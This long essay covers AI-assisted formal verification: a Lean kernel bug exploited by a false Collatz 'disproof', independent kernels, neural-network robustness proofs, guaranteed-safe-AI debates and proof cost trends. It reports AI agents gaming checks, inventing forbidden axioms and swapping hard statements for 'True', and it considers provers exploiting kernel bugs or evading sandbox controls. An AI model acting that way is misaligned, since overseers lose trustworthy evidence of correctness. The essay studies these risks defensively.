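The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry", the keyword that stands in for a missing proof in Lean. De Moura (2026) recounts its history in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, published on 1 August.

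The bug concerned data types defined in terms of themselves. For example, a tree can be a node that holds a list of smaller trees. Because the new type appears inside another type, "list", the kernel builds an auxiliary type to handle it. If a type had a parameter that none of its data used, that parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type before the kernel had checked it. In Kumar's proof, this parameter contained a malformed expression that treated a value of one type as if it belonged to another. That was enough to derive a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

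*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), a warning to a security mailing list, used the same bug to prove that 0 = 1. Even with its strictest checking on, Lean reported that the proof depended on no axioms, so the checks that catch an added axiom or a "sorry" did not catch this proof.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. De Moura describes the bug as a programming error, not a flaw in the logic that the kernel implements.

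Someone writing ordinary proofs was very unlikely to run into the bug. The part of Lean that reads users' files rejects the malformed expression, so an attacker had to run a program inside Lean that sent it directly to the kernel. But Brossard notes that importing somebody else's library can be enough to run such a program. The only published result that either account names as false is the Collatz "disproof". Brossard still advised organisations that use Lean for security to recheck their existing proofs with the repaired kernel, which takes computer time but no new proof work.

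### Checking with several kernels

Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. Nanoda inspected the place that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported. The proof exploited both bugs by using the place that Lean's kernel skipped to hide an expression designed to pass the unfixed version of nanoda. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

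In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, criticizes the practice of storing proofs. Isabelle doesn't need to store them, because only its kernel can create theorems. Lean stores them partly so that other programs can check them, which Paulson compares to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed, and he thinks storing proofs has led designers to put too much into the kernel. He also acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs.

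Two days later, de Moura reported in his postmortem that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had searched Lean's kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found several more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. De Moura also defends stored proofs on security grounds. An attacker who can run programs inside Lean can alter its memory, so the kernel has to be able to check a finished proof in a separate process. When an untrusted AI writes the proofs, this seems to me the stronger argument, as long as the second kernel is independent.

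That condition is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose each of two kernels wrongly accepts one invalid proof in a million. If their faults are unrelated, both will accept about one in a trillion randomly chosen invalid proofs. But an AI can deliberately search for an invalid proof that both accept, and it needs to find only one. A later Lean release fixed another kernel bug that had let through an invalid proof, which nanoda had also accepted.

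The more lasting remedy is to prove the checker correct. On 30 July, Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that this checker worked on a sizeable part of Lean's mathematical library, but that the extra bookkeeping made it too slow. Its successor, con-leche, doesn't need this bookkeeping, because Claude proved in general that anything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche can't accept one.

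De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the con-leche kernel checks Lean's whole mathematical library in about 100 seconds on eight threads, executing fewer instructions than the official kernel. By October, a single command could recheck a project with four additional kernels, including con-leche and nanoda.

This is somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche. The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent. The compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a working program could have bugs too. To guard against these, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved with Aeneas that the translation follows the same algorithm. The same bug is unlikely to exist in both Lean's and Rust's compilers.

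Size may become the larger problem. In November 2026, six checkers accepted Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) puts the proof at 17.4 million lines of Lean. Another Lean project has passed 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of more than a billion. De Moura writes that the current way of exporting proofs to external kernels will not work at that scale.

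### Buzzard's four questions

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026), Kevin Buzzard, who is formalising Fermat's Last Theorem by hand, discusses what the papers' Lean code establishes. He says around 45 percent of the papers have Lean code, although his count of 290 theorems would make it 40 percent. OpenAI has retracted three papers over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

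Buzzard sets out four questions to ask before believing that Lean has checked a theorem:

1. Does the statement in Lean match the statement in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the axioms it is supposed to use?
4. Does a second kernel accept it?

For about 38 of the 290, the answer to the first question is no, because the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. For many of the other papers, nobody had yet worked through all four questions, though Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures.

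Comparing statements can take a lot of work. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert sees this at once, but the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of those lines. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's proof went through, since a statement with a wrong definition would probably be false.

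That reasoning works for a famous theorem, which mathematicians already had good reason to believe. It is much weaker for a new safety property, where a mistake in a definition may make the property easier to prove.

Compiling a large proof can require special equipment. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he told the company he couldn't comment on it until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also isolated the code from the rest of his computer, because unfamiliar code can in principle delete files while it compiles.

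A program called comparator automates part of the work. According to Lean's instructions, the user supplies the theorem's statement and a list of permitted axioms, and the AI supplies a proof in a separate file. Comparator checks that the proof establishes the same theorem using only those axioms, and it can also run nanoda. It would not have stopped Kumar's proof, because the July bug worked through comparator too (Lean, 2026).

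*The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, applied the four questions to the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file in this small sample, but thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. Two files also no longer compiled with the newest version of Lean.

### The model of the processor

Proofs about software also depend on a model of how the program runs, and no kernel can check that this model is accurate. The theorems about Signal and about crash-free libraries cover compiled programs, so they depend on a model of the processor but don't require the compiler to be correct.

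Leip argues that this is a good trade, because a complete model of the processor is smaller than one of the source language, and the same model works for every language and compiler as well as for hand-written machine code. The model can still be wrong. Take a program that builds a mask in which the lowest n bits are 1:

```
mask = (1 << n) - 1
```

In ordinary arithmetic, shifting a 32-bit number left by 32 places pushes out every bit and leaves zero. An x86 processor uses only the last five bits of the shift distance, so it reads 32 as 0 and doesn't shift at all:

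| n | Mask in a model with ordinary arithmetic | Mask on an x86 processor |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0x000000FF | 0x000000FF |
| 31 | 0x7FFFFFFF | 0x7FFFFFFF |
| 32 | 0xFFFFFFFF | 0x00000000 |

If a program uses this mask to select which bits of two keys to compare, then with n = 32 the real processor compares no bits and treats any two keys as equal. The program can still be proved correct in the faulty model, and all of Lean's kernels would accept that proof because none of them checks whether the model matches the processor. This is the same kind of gap as the overflow in binary search, but at a lower level.

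Engineers can look for such errors by running an instruction on a real processor and in the model with the same random inputs. A few tests would expose the faulty shift. Microsoft's team tested most of its descriptions of special instructions roughly this way.

Rare errors are much harder to find. Early versions of Intel's 1993 Pentium processor divided incorrectly for about one in nine billion random pairs of numbers, so a model that followed the manual perfectly would have been wrong about the chip. Manuals also leave some results undefined, and a model that records what one processor does in those cases may be wrong for another.

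Some projects keep the model manageable by limiting what it covers. According to de Moura's April talk, Kraken, Google's x86 model in Lean, is meant for sequential programs that use the common registers and memory. If AI helps write the processor model as well as the proof, as it did for Zellic, the checker catches only mistakes in the proof.

### What a more capable prover would exploit

Breitner has not seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. He calls the worry theoretical and the apparent counterexamples publicity stunts. De Moura is more worried, and Brossard quotes him as saying of the Collatz case that "this is going to keep happening."

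Agents take easier shortcuts without being asked. CryptoProver's agent made up axioms, which its instructions forbade, and the agents that ported CompCert replaced difficult statements with "True". AI can also find real kernel bugs when asked. A week before the Collatz fix, Lean (2026) repaired another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. If an agent looked for a kernel bug because a proof was too hard, it would be using only abilities that models have already shown.

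Still, developers can do more about kernel bugs than about the other risks. The kernel's code is small, defenders can use the same AI to search it for bugs, and verifying the kernel rules out whole classes of error. After fixing a bug, developers can recheck old proofs with the repaired checker.

Processor models and definitions are harder to protect from errors than a kernel is. The specifications and processor semantics behind Signal's proofs are several times as long as a kernel, and checking the proofs with a second kernel doesn't catch errors in them. The danger is greatest when the AI writes the program as well as the proof. An error in the model affects an existing program only if the program happens to use an instruction in a way the model gets wrong, but an AI that keeps changing its program until the proof goes through may settle on code that is correct only in the model.

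## Proofs about AI systems themselves

Verified code in Signal or Windows gives a hostile AI fewer flaws to exploit, but it does not restrain the AI itself. Restraining the AI would require proofs about the software around the model, the trained network inside it, or the effects of the model's actions in the world.

### The software around a model

An AI agent acts through ordinary programs that run its commands, check its permissions and keep it inside a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer. Engineers could try to prove a theorem such as:

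*No command takes effect outside the sandbox unless the permission check has approved it.*

The proof can treat the model's output as an arbitrary string of bytes, as the no-crash proofs treat an untrusted file. The theorem then holds however capable the model becomes, and nobody has to understand the network. The methods that worked for cryptographic code should apply here with few changes. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest similar guarantees for hardware, such as AI chips that work only in one place, stop working after a set date, or can be switched off remotely.

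The theorem does not guarantee that an approved command is harmless. Suppose the check lets an agent send ordinary queries to databases on the internet. In a 2024 debate about such guarantees, one participant asked how anyone could prove that the queries never trigger an unknown bug in an old version of MySQL, a common database program, on someone else's server. The proof would need an exact model of every server the agent can reach. If the permission check is a neural network that judges whether a command looks dangerous, the protection is also limited by that network's accuracy.

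### Local robustness

A trained network is easy to reason about in one respect, because its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and a fairly short list of arithmetic operations define its output exactly. But there is usually no specification of what the network should do, because people use networks for tasks they can't define, such as recognising a cat.

Researchers therefore mostly prove a modest property, local robustness. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, define it for a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes. Take an input x₀ that the network classifies correctly and a small number ε. In its most common form, the property is:

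*If no number in an input x differs from the corresponding number in x₀ by more than ε, the network gives x the same class as x₀.*

Attackers can often find a change to a photo that people don't notice but that makes a network mistake one object for another. Testing can't rule such changes out, because there are too many to try. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each may stay the same or move one step up or down, the image has more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ versions.

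### A proof with two neurons

Verifiers cover all these versions at once by calculating how far each neuron's value can move. The network below has one input and two neurons. Each neuron applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

```
h1 = max(0, x)
h2 = max(0, -x)
score = 1.5 - h1 - h2          (answer "yes" if the score is above 0)
```

For x = 0 the score is 1.5, so the answer is "yes". We want to prove that it stays "yes" for every x between −1 and 1.

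Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least compute, calculates a lower and an upper bound for each neuron and uses them to bound the next layer. Here h1 and h2 both lie between 0 and 1, so the score is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This doesn't rule out a negative score, which would mean "no". The real score never falls that low, because h1 and h2 could both be 1 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time. The bound is too low because the intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same x.

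A better method, CROWN, keeps this connection by bounding each neuron with a straight line. Between −1 and 1, the graph of each neuron never rises above the line that joins its two ends:

```
h1 <= (x + 1) / 2
h2 <= (1 - x) / 2
```

When we add the two lines, x cancels out, so h1 + h2 is at most 1 and the score is at least 0.5, which proves that the answer is "yes" for the whole range.

If the lines are too loose, the verifier can split the problem into cases. When x is zero or more, h2 is 0 and h1 equals x, so the score is exactly 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. The other case is symmetric. Each split settles whether one neuron is active, so a network with n unsettled neurons may need 2ⁿ cases. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin note, the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

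Bounds also get looser from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the calculation between two graphics processors, which forced them to use plain intervals in parts of the network. For a network with two layers of 256 neurons, the final bounds hardly changed. They moved by up to 5.6 with four layers and by almost 800 with six. The bounds were still valid, but ones that loose are unlikely to prove anything useful.

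### What size of network verifiers can handle

Developers of these tools compete every year on the same problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The networks differed enormously in size:

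| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | 30 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Street-scene generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 |

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how difficult a problem is. The largest scene generators have 68 million parameters, but only five inputs can vary. Some of the 18 problems for VGG16 allow changes to a single pixel, while others allow changes to every pixel. The overall success rate of 94 percent also depends on which problems the organisers received, so it is weak evidence about other networks.

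Transformers are the most relevant type because language models are transformers. Those in the transformer benchmark have two or three layers. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow, and replaced one kind of layer with another that is easier to verify. They classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers models up to the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Today's large open models have thousands of times as many. The method is meant to show that small changes to the numbers that represent a text don't change which token the model predicts next. For changes within a radius of 0.002, it succeeded on 40 percent of 50 samples. This isn't a strict proof, because the calculated error bounds include a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, the success rate was 54 percent, but tests showed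 that some of the guarantees were false, so the researchers raised the factor to 2. They then found no false guarantees in 150 GPT-2 tests, which is good evidence but not proof.

Memory is one obstacle to going further. CROWN's successors adjust the slope of a line for every unsettled neuron, and do this for thousands of cases in parallel. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that these slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes for a network whose weights take up 1.5 megabytes.

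Training a network to be easy to verify also makes it less accurate. The competition included six image classifiers that researchers had trained for provable robustness. One of them classified 83.5 percent of test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for only 66.0 percent when each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent. The verifier ran out of time on 5 percent of the images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

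### Verifiers without a proof checker

Most of these verifiers report that a property holds without producing a proof that a small, independent checker could examine, so users have to trust the whole program. In 2026, eight of the thirteen tools at least once gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. Ladner and colleagues want to require checkable proofs eventually.

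Rounding creates another gap. The methods behind many verifiers assume exact real numbers, but both the verifier and the network compute with rounded ones, so a property proved by a very narrow margin may not hold when the network runs. The binary search proof had a similar problem because it assumed integers of unlimited size.

AI can already help build verifiers. Two researchers wrote Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8. It came second, solving 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. But accepting an AI-written verifier's output without a proof for each answer requires much more trust than accepting an AI-written Lean proof.

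### Robust does not mean safe

A network that labels every picture a cat is perfectly robust, because no change to the picture changes the label. Robustness is therefore a weak specification, like a sorting specification that a program can meet by always returning an empty list.

For language, it's hard even to say which inputs should count as close together. The sentence filter in the competition is meant to detect, for example, when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. A separate language model first turns the sentence into numbers, and the small network classifies those. The benchmark counts an input as "the same question in other words" if its numbers fall inside the smallest box around those of many generated rewordings. The verifier then tries to prove that the filter gives the same answer everywhere in the box. Even if the proof succeeds, an attacker can use a rewording that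 falls outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the much larger language model that produces the numbers.

Engineers can state stronger properties for collision-avoidance networks, covering whole ranges of real situations, because the inputs have a physical meaning. Each network receives five numbers about the positions and movements of two aircraft and chooses among five pieces of advice on whether and how to turn. Researchers have checked ten such properties across 45 networks. When they first did so, some proofs took days and others never finished, while the 2026 competition allowed less than two minutes for each.

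### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used knowledge of how small transformers work to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. The transformers had learned to return the largest of K numbers.

The obvious proof is to run the network on every possible input and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but the proof is as long as possible. If the input is K = 4 numbers, each with 64 possible values, it takes 64⁴, or about 17 million, runs. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so covering every eight-token text would take about 4 × 10³⁷ runs.

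Understanding the network allows a shorter proof. Suppose researchers find that it attends most to the largest number and copies that number to the output. They can then compare the attention it gives to each pair of numbers in only 64 × 64 = 4,096 checks, and examine the copying step separately. But the proof has to assume that anything else the network does always causes as much harm as possible, so it guarantees a lower accuracy than the network really has. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a tension between a tight bound on accuracy and a short proof, and a better explanation improves what researchers can achieve on both.

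Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies and tested them on networks trained from 151 random starting points, with four values of K. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was small errors with no recognisable structure, which compound from layer to layer.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula that shows why this is so serious:

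*error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error*

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K is 2 for every layer and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and about 41 after twelve. The real error may be tiny, but the bound has to cover the worst case.

The same paper also addresses the problem that people had to write each of these proofs by hand for one model and one task. It derives a general recipe from a crosscoder, which breaks down the activity in many layers of a network into features that people may be able to interpret. The resulting bounds guarantee something for single layers of one type, but nothing for whole models. Part of the error arises because several features act on a neuron together, while the proof mainly considers the strongest one. In a language model with 33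 million parameters that writes simple stories, the strongest feature accounted for only 30 percent of their total effect on average. A change to the crosscoder's training raised this to 80 percent, but the crosscoder then described the model's activity about 20 percent less accurately.

So far, compact proofs have been more useful for judging explanations of networks than for making networks safe. Even a tight bound for a large model would not be enough for safety, because if an agent provably acts correctly in 99.9 percent of cases, an attacker would look for the remaining 0.1 percent.

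### World models

People worry about AI mostly because of what it might do in the world, and proofs about software cover only part of that. Andrew Dickson, a critic of the more ambitious proposals, illustrated this in 2024 with the Perseverance rover. Engineers had verified that bugs would not make its landing software fail. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software faults account for only about a fifth of the risk. A rover with verified software can still land badly if a transistor fails or the wind is stronger than expected.

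The Guaranteed Safe AI framework, set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024), is meant to include an AI system's surroundings in the proof. ARIA's gatekeeper plan was a version of it. The framework combines a world model, a safety specification that defines which outcomes count as harm, and a verifier that ideally proves that the probability of harm in the world model stays below a stated limit. It also allows weaker verifiers, such as ones that only estimate the probability with a known margin of error.

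Something like this already works for small physical systems. In one benchmark from the 2026 competition, a neural network steers a simulated drone in a vertical plane. The networks involved have 275 parameters in total, and six numbers describe the drone's state. The task is to verify a Lyapunov function, which shows that the drone settles into the desired position. The world model is itself a small network trained to imitate the drone's flight, so a proof of stability applies to that model, and only measurements can show how closely the model matches a real drone.

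### Can a DNA sequence be proved harmless?

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that a machine that makes DNA could require a guarantee that the risk from each requested sequence is below a set limit, which is a much harder test of the framework.

The specification would have to define harm. A DNA sequence could be the genome of a new virus, or someone could insert it into human cells with a gene-editing tool. It might harm only people with a rare condition, or do damage only years later. The world model would have to predict all these effects, and the proof would have to cover every way someone might use the DNA.

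Dickson first objects that no complete model of the physical world exists to support such a proof. He argues that precisely predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating it in a whole human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex, and a year contains more than 26,000 periods of 20 minutes.

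Steve Omohundro, who wrote *Provably safe systems* with Tegmark, replied that physics does have a complete theory of everything that happens in daily life. Engineers use simpler models based on this theory to build bridges that stand for centuries. He suggests writing the engineers' rules in Lean so that anyone can check that a design follows them.

Another participant answered that these rules work because the engineers want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could probably design one that followed every rule and still fell down, and an AI that searched for such a design would be even more dangerous. This seems to me the strongest objection in the debate. Omohundro gives an example called Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads certain memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. A proof that treats memory as perfect ones and zeros misses this attack.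 Omohundro concludes that the proof must include the electrical behaviour of the chip, but people can only include effects they know about.

A low probability in the theorem doesn't solve this problem either. A simple inequality applies to any such proof:

*real risk ≤ risk in the world model + probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters*

If a proof limits the risk of failure within its model of the system to one in a billion, but experts see a 1 percent chance that the model leaves out something important, they can guarantee only a total risk of about 1 percent. An adversary who looks for such omissions may find one much more than 1 percent of the time.

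### Missing data and changing machines

Dickson's second objection is that even a perfect model needs data about the world's initial state. In 2024, scientists at Google mapped one millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and the map still needed correction by hand. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce 1.4 million petabytes, and the map would not show the brain's activity.

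Omohundro generally answers such difficulties by saying that a proof doesn't have to simulate anything. For example, without friction, the total energy E of a weight on a spring never changes, so if the spring has stiffness k, the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. With an energy of 2 joules and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, that is 20 centimetres, however long it swings. We don't need to know its position or speed at the start, only its energy. Lyapunov functions work in a similar way. For a virus in a human body, however, nobody knows of any quantity that would allow such a short argument.

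For DNA, Omohundro therefore proposes a much easier theorem:

*The machine makes a sequence only if the sequence carries a valid digital signature from the responsible authority.*

*Provably safe systems* describes a machine that refuses to make a virus without a proof of safety. In Omohundro's version, the proof covers only the procedure by which an authority approves sequences, so it needs a model of the machine's software, electronics and cryptography, but not of biology. Such a machine could stop a thief or a rogue AI from ordering smallpox, as long as nobody can forge a signature or rebuild the machine. The authority still has to decide which sequences are safe, using the same laboratory work and expert judgement as today.

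The third objection is that a proof stops applying when the world no longer matches it. Someone who buys a DNA machine can't easily tell whether its circuits are the ones in the proof, or whether somebody has replaced a part since the last inspection. Dickson concludes that such proofs would require continuous physical inspections. The problem is worse for an AI service on the internet, because users can't see which model is answering them.

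Omohundro replies that sensors and robots could do much of this work. Each machine would have a digital record of its parts and maintenance, with formal rules for every step from the factory onwards, and would erase its cryptographic keys if anyone tampered with it. The two sides partly agree, since both expect constant monitoring. But the sensors would then become part of the trusted base, and Tegmark and Omohundro listed provable tamper detection as an unsolved problem.

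The participants also discussed the container ship that lost power in March 2024 and brought down a bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. One pointed out that power supplies never fail in a circuit diagram, while a model of every atom in the ship would be impossible to calculate. Somebody has to choose a level of detail in between, and the failure may come from something below that level. Omohundro accepted that proofs can't prevent physical failures, but he wants proofs to limit how likely failures are, how much damage they do and how easily an attacker can cause them.

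### Whether AI can supply the models

Dickson also argued that AI would help with all this too late. He expected AI to become good at proofs, which has happened, but he thought the main difficulty lay in models and specifications. Experts have worked on those for decades, and he doubted that even many AI systems as skilled as human experts would change much soon.

That looks too pessimistic for computers. AI has already helped write a model of x86 processors and exact descriptions of thousands of Python functions. But the agents could check these against the real processors and functions with almost no effort. A model of the immune system would need experiments on cells, animals and people, which take months or years however quickly an AI can think of them.

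Omohundro said during the debate that he mainly wants to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI. He does not expect to prove that a network like the human brain will always act safely. His practical proposals therefore depend mostly on proofs about software and hardware, where the evidence for AI provers is strongest. A hostile AI could still act outside the protected systems. Omohundro calls the danger of an AI that hides and gathers resources "potentially huge". He says his long-term designs require all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure.

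### Turning what a network knows into code

Tegmark's alternative is to use powerful networks to discover methods, and then deploy only verified code. In his November 2025 talk, he used the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as a hypothetical example. If Bengio found a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write a program and would then verify it, rather than put him on board to steer.

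Replacing a network with code avoids the hardest part of compact proofs, because nobody has to prove that the code behaves like the network. For example, a short program can replace a network that has learned to find the largest of four numbers, and the proof is then about the program. The method requires an AI that can express its skill as code, a specification of what the code should do, and code that performs about as well as the network.

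AI can already write programs with proofs when a specification exists. GPT-6 Astra added three proven optimisations to CompCert, turning some of its knowledge of compilers into code that people can use without trusting the model. Tegmark's own figures, which are older, show that AI given a specification wrote both a program and its proof in 82 percent of cases in the verification language Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. In all these cases, however, people had already defined the task, which makes it easier than extracting a skill that only the network has.

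One benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues comes closer to extraction. It uses a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. Researchers approximated the network with simple linear formulas, each covering a limited range of positions and angles. The verifier must prove that, within each range, the network's output stays within a stated distance of the formula's output. If it succeeds, engineers can reason about the formulas instead of the network, which has some 200,000 parameters.

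The task is only manageable because a second network replaces the camera. It generates an image from the aircraft's position, its angle and two numbers that represent everything else, such as changes in the surroundings. A real camera may capture a puddle or another aircraft that this network never generates. The formulas would give engineers readable code, but the proof would not cover what the aircraft does in those cases.

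For other skills, the specification is the larger problem. Suppose an AI turned its ability to recognise cats into a program. Engineers could prove that the program never crashes and always finishes, but not that it recognises cats, because nobody has a mathematical definition of how a cat looks. They could read the code and perhaps notice that it relies on something irrelevant, such as the sofa in the background. But if the code consisted of millions of small rules, reading it might be no easier than understanding the AI's neural network.

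## Whether proofs are getting cheaper fast enough

Even for software and hardware, where AI provers do best, a proof helps only if it is finished before someone exploits the flaws it would have ruled out. Proofs have become much cheaper within a year, but over the same period AI has become more capable, the amount of code has grown, and AI has found more flaws in it.

### What "keeping pace" could mean

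Proofs could keep pace with AI capability, the volume of new code, or the speed at which AI finds flaws, and they may keep up with one but not another.

AI developers rebuild the software around a model as new models come out, so a proof about that software has to be ready before the next rebuild. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examines how quickly this cycle is speeding up in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimates that capabilities now advance about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI doing part of the research. Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the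 evidence that METR found most informative. If METR is right, AI provers will speed up too, since they run on the same models, but the people who write and review specifications will not.

For new code, the price of a proof matters less than its ratio to the price of the code. AI agents wrote an unverified C compiler for less than 20 cents a line, while Microsoft's cryptographic proofs cost a few dollars a line. At three dollars, the proof costs about 15 times as much as the code. For seL4, the proof took about nine times as much work as the program. This is a rough comparison between different kinds of software, but it suggests that AI has cut the cost of code at least as much as the cost of proofs. A company that could once afford proofs for a tenth of its code may still be able to afford only that share, even though each proof costs far less.

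The amount of code is also large. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a tester completing a 680,000-line code migration in less than a day. At three dollars a line, proofs about the migrated code would cost about $2 million.

### Theorem's projection

Theorem, the company that worked with Anthropic on the no-crash proofs, estimates that verification speed doubled about every two months across seven models released from May to September 2026. It puts the cost of verifying OpenSSL at about $220,000. It also expects that AI could verify 95 percent of the machine code in the Nix software collection by the end of 2027, for about $134 million. Nix, a system for building and installing software, has more than 100,000 packages in its collection.

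That is far below the 450 person-years that verifying 200,000 lines of OpenSSL would take at seL4's rate, but seL4's theorem is much stronger than one that only rules out crashes. A project on the scale of Nix is realistic only for a property like crash-freedom, which people can state once for all programs. By the end of 2027, nobody could write a correct description of what each package should do.

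The Nix figure also depends on prices continuing to fall. If $220,000 is today's price for OpenSSL, $134 million would pay for about 600 libraries of that size.

Theorem describes its business as building AI "as capable at program verification as it is at writing Python", so it benefits if people expect cheap proofs. Its estimate may still be right, and the October proofs are good evidence that the method works on real libraries. A bigger weakness is that the trend runs only from May to September, which is long enough for little more than two doublings, or a four- to sixfold improvement. Extending it to the end of 2027 requires seven more doublings, or a further 128-fold improvement.

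Part of the trend may be that AI in general is getting cheaper, for attackers as well as for people proving systems secure. Opus 5.5 came out two months after Opus 5 and, according to Anthropic, costs 40 percent less to run on typical work, so the same money buys 1.67 times as much. If prices kept falling at that rate, the work done per dollar would double in less than three months, even if the models got no better at proofs.

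Even if proving speed doubles every two months, the price of a proof could fall much more slowly. When Sun and colleagues verified the same cryptographic library with two models, Claude Fable 5 was 5.5 times as fast as Opus 4.8, but its run cost a little more than half as much.

### Why METR's doubling time is longer

METR measures progress by having models attempt a large set of mostly software tasks that people have also done, and rates each task by how long it took the people. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

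Over a year, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives a tenfold increase, and a doubling time of two months gives a 64-fold one. But the time horizon measures how long a task a model can manage, while Theorem's figure measures how quickly models get through verification work, so the difference does not show that verification is improving faster than AI capability. Suppose a new model proves the same lemmas as the old one in half the time and gets stuck on the same hard ones. Its speed has doubled, but its horizon may not have changed. Another model might be no faster but able to design a shared set of lemmas for a project with many modules, which the agents that Ye and colleagues tested failed to do. It could then produce proofs that earlier models could not produce at any price, but a speed test on easier proofs would not show this.

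Proof writing also suits current training methods unusually well. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up in three measures of AI progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. In both fields a computer can check answers, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where a computer can't check the answers.

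METR's newer tasks support the warning. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Designing an evaluation is somewhat like writing a specification, since both require deciding what should count as success. AI may therefore improve more slowly at the verification work that people still do than either doubling time suggests.

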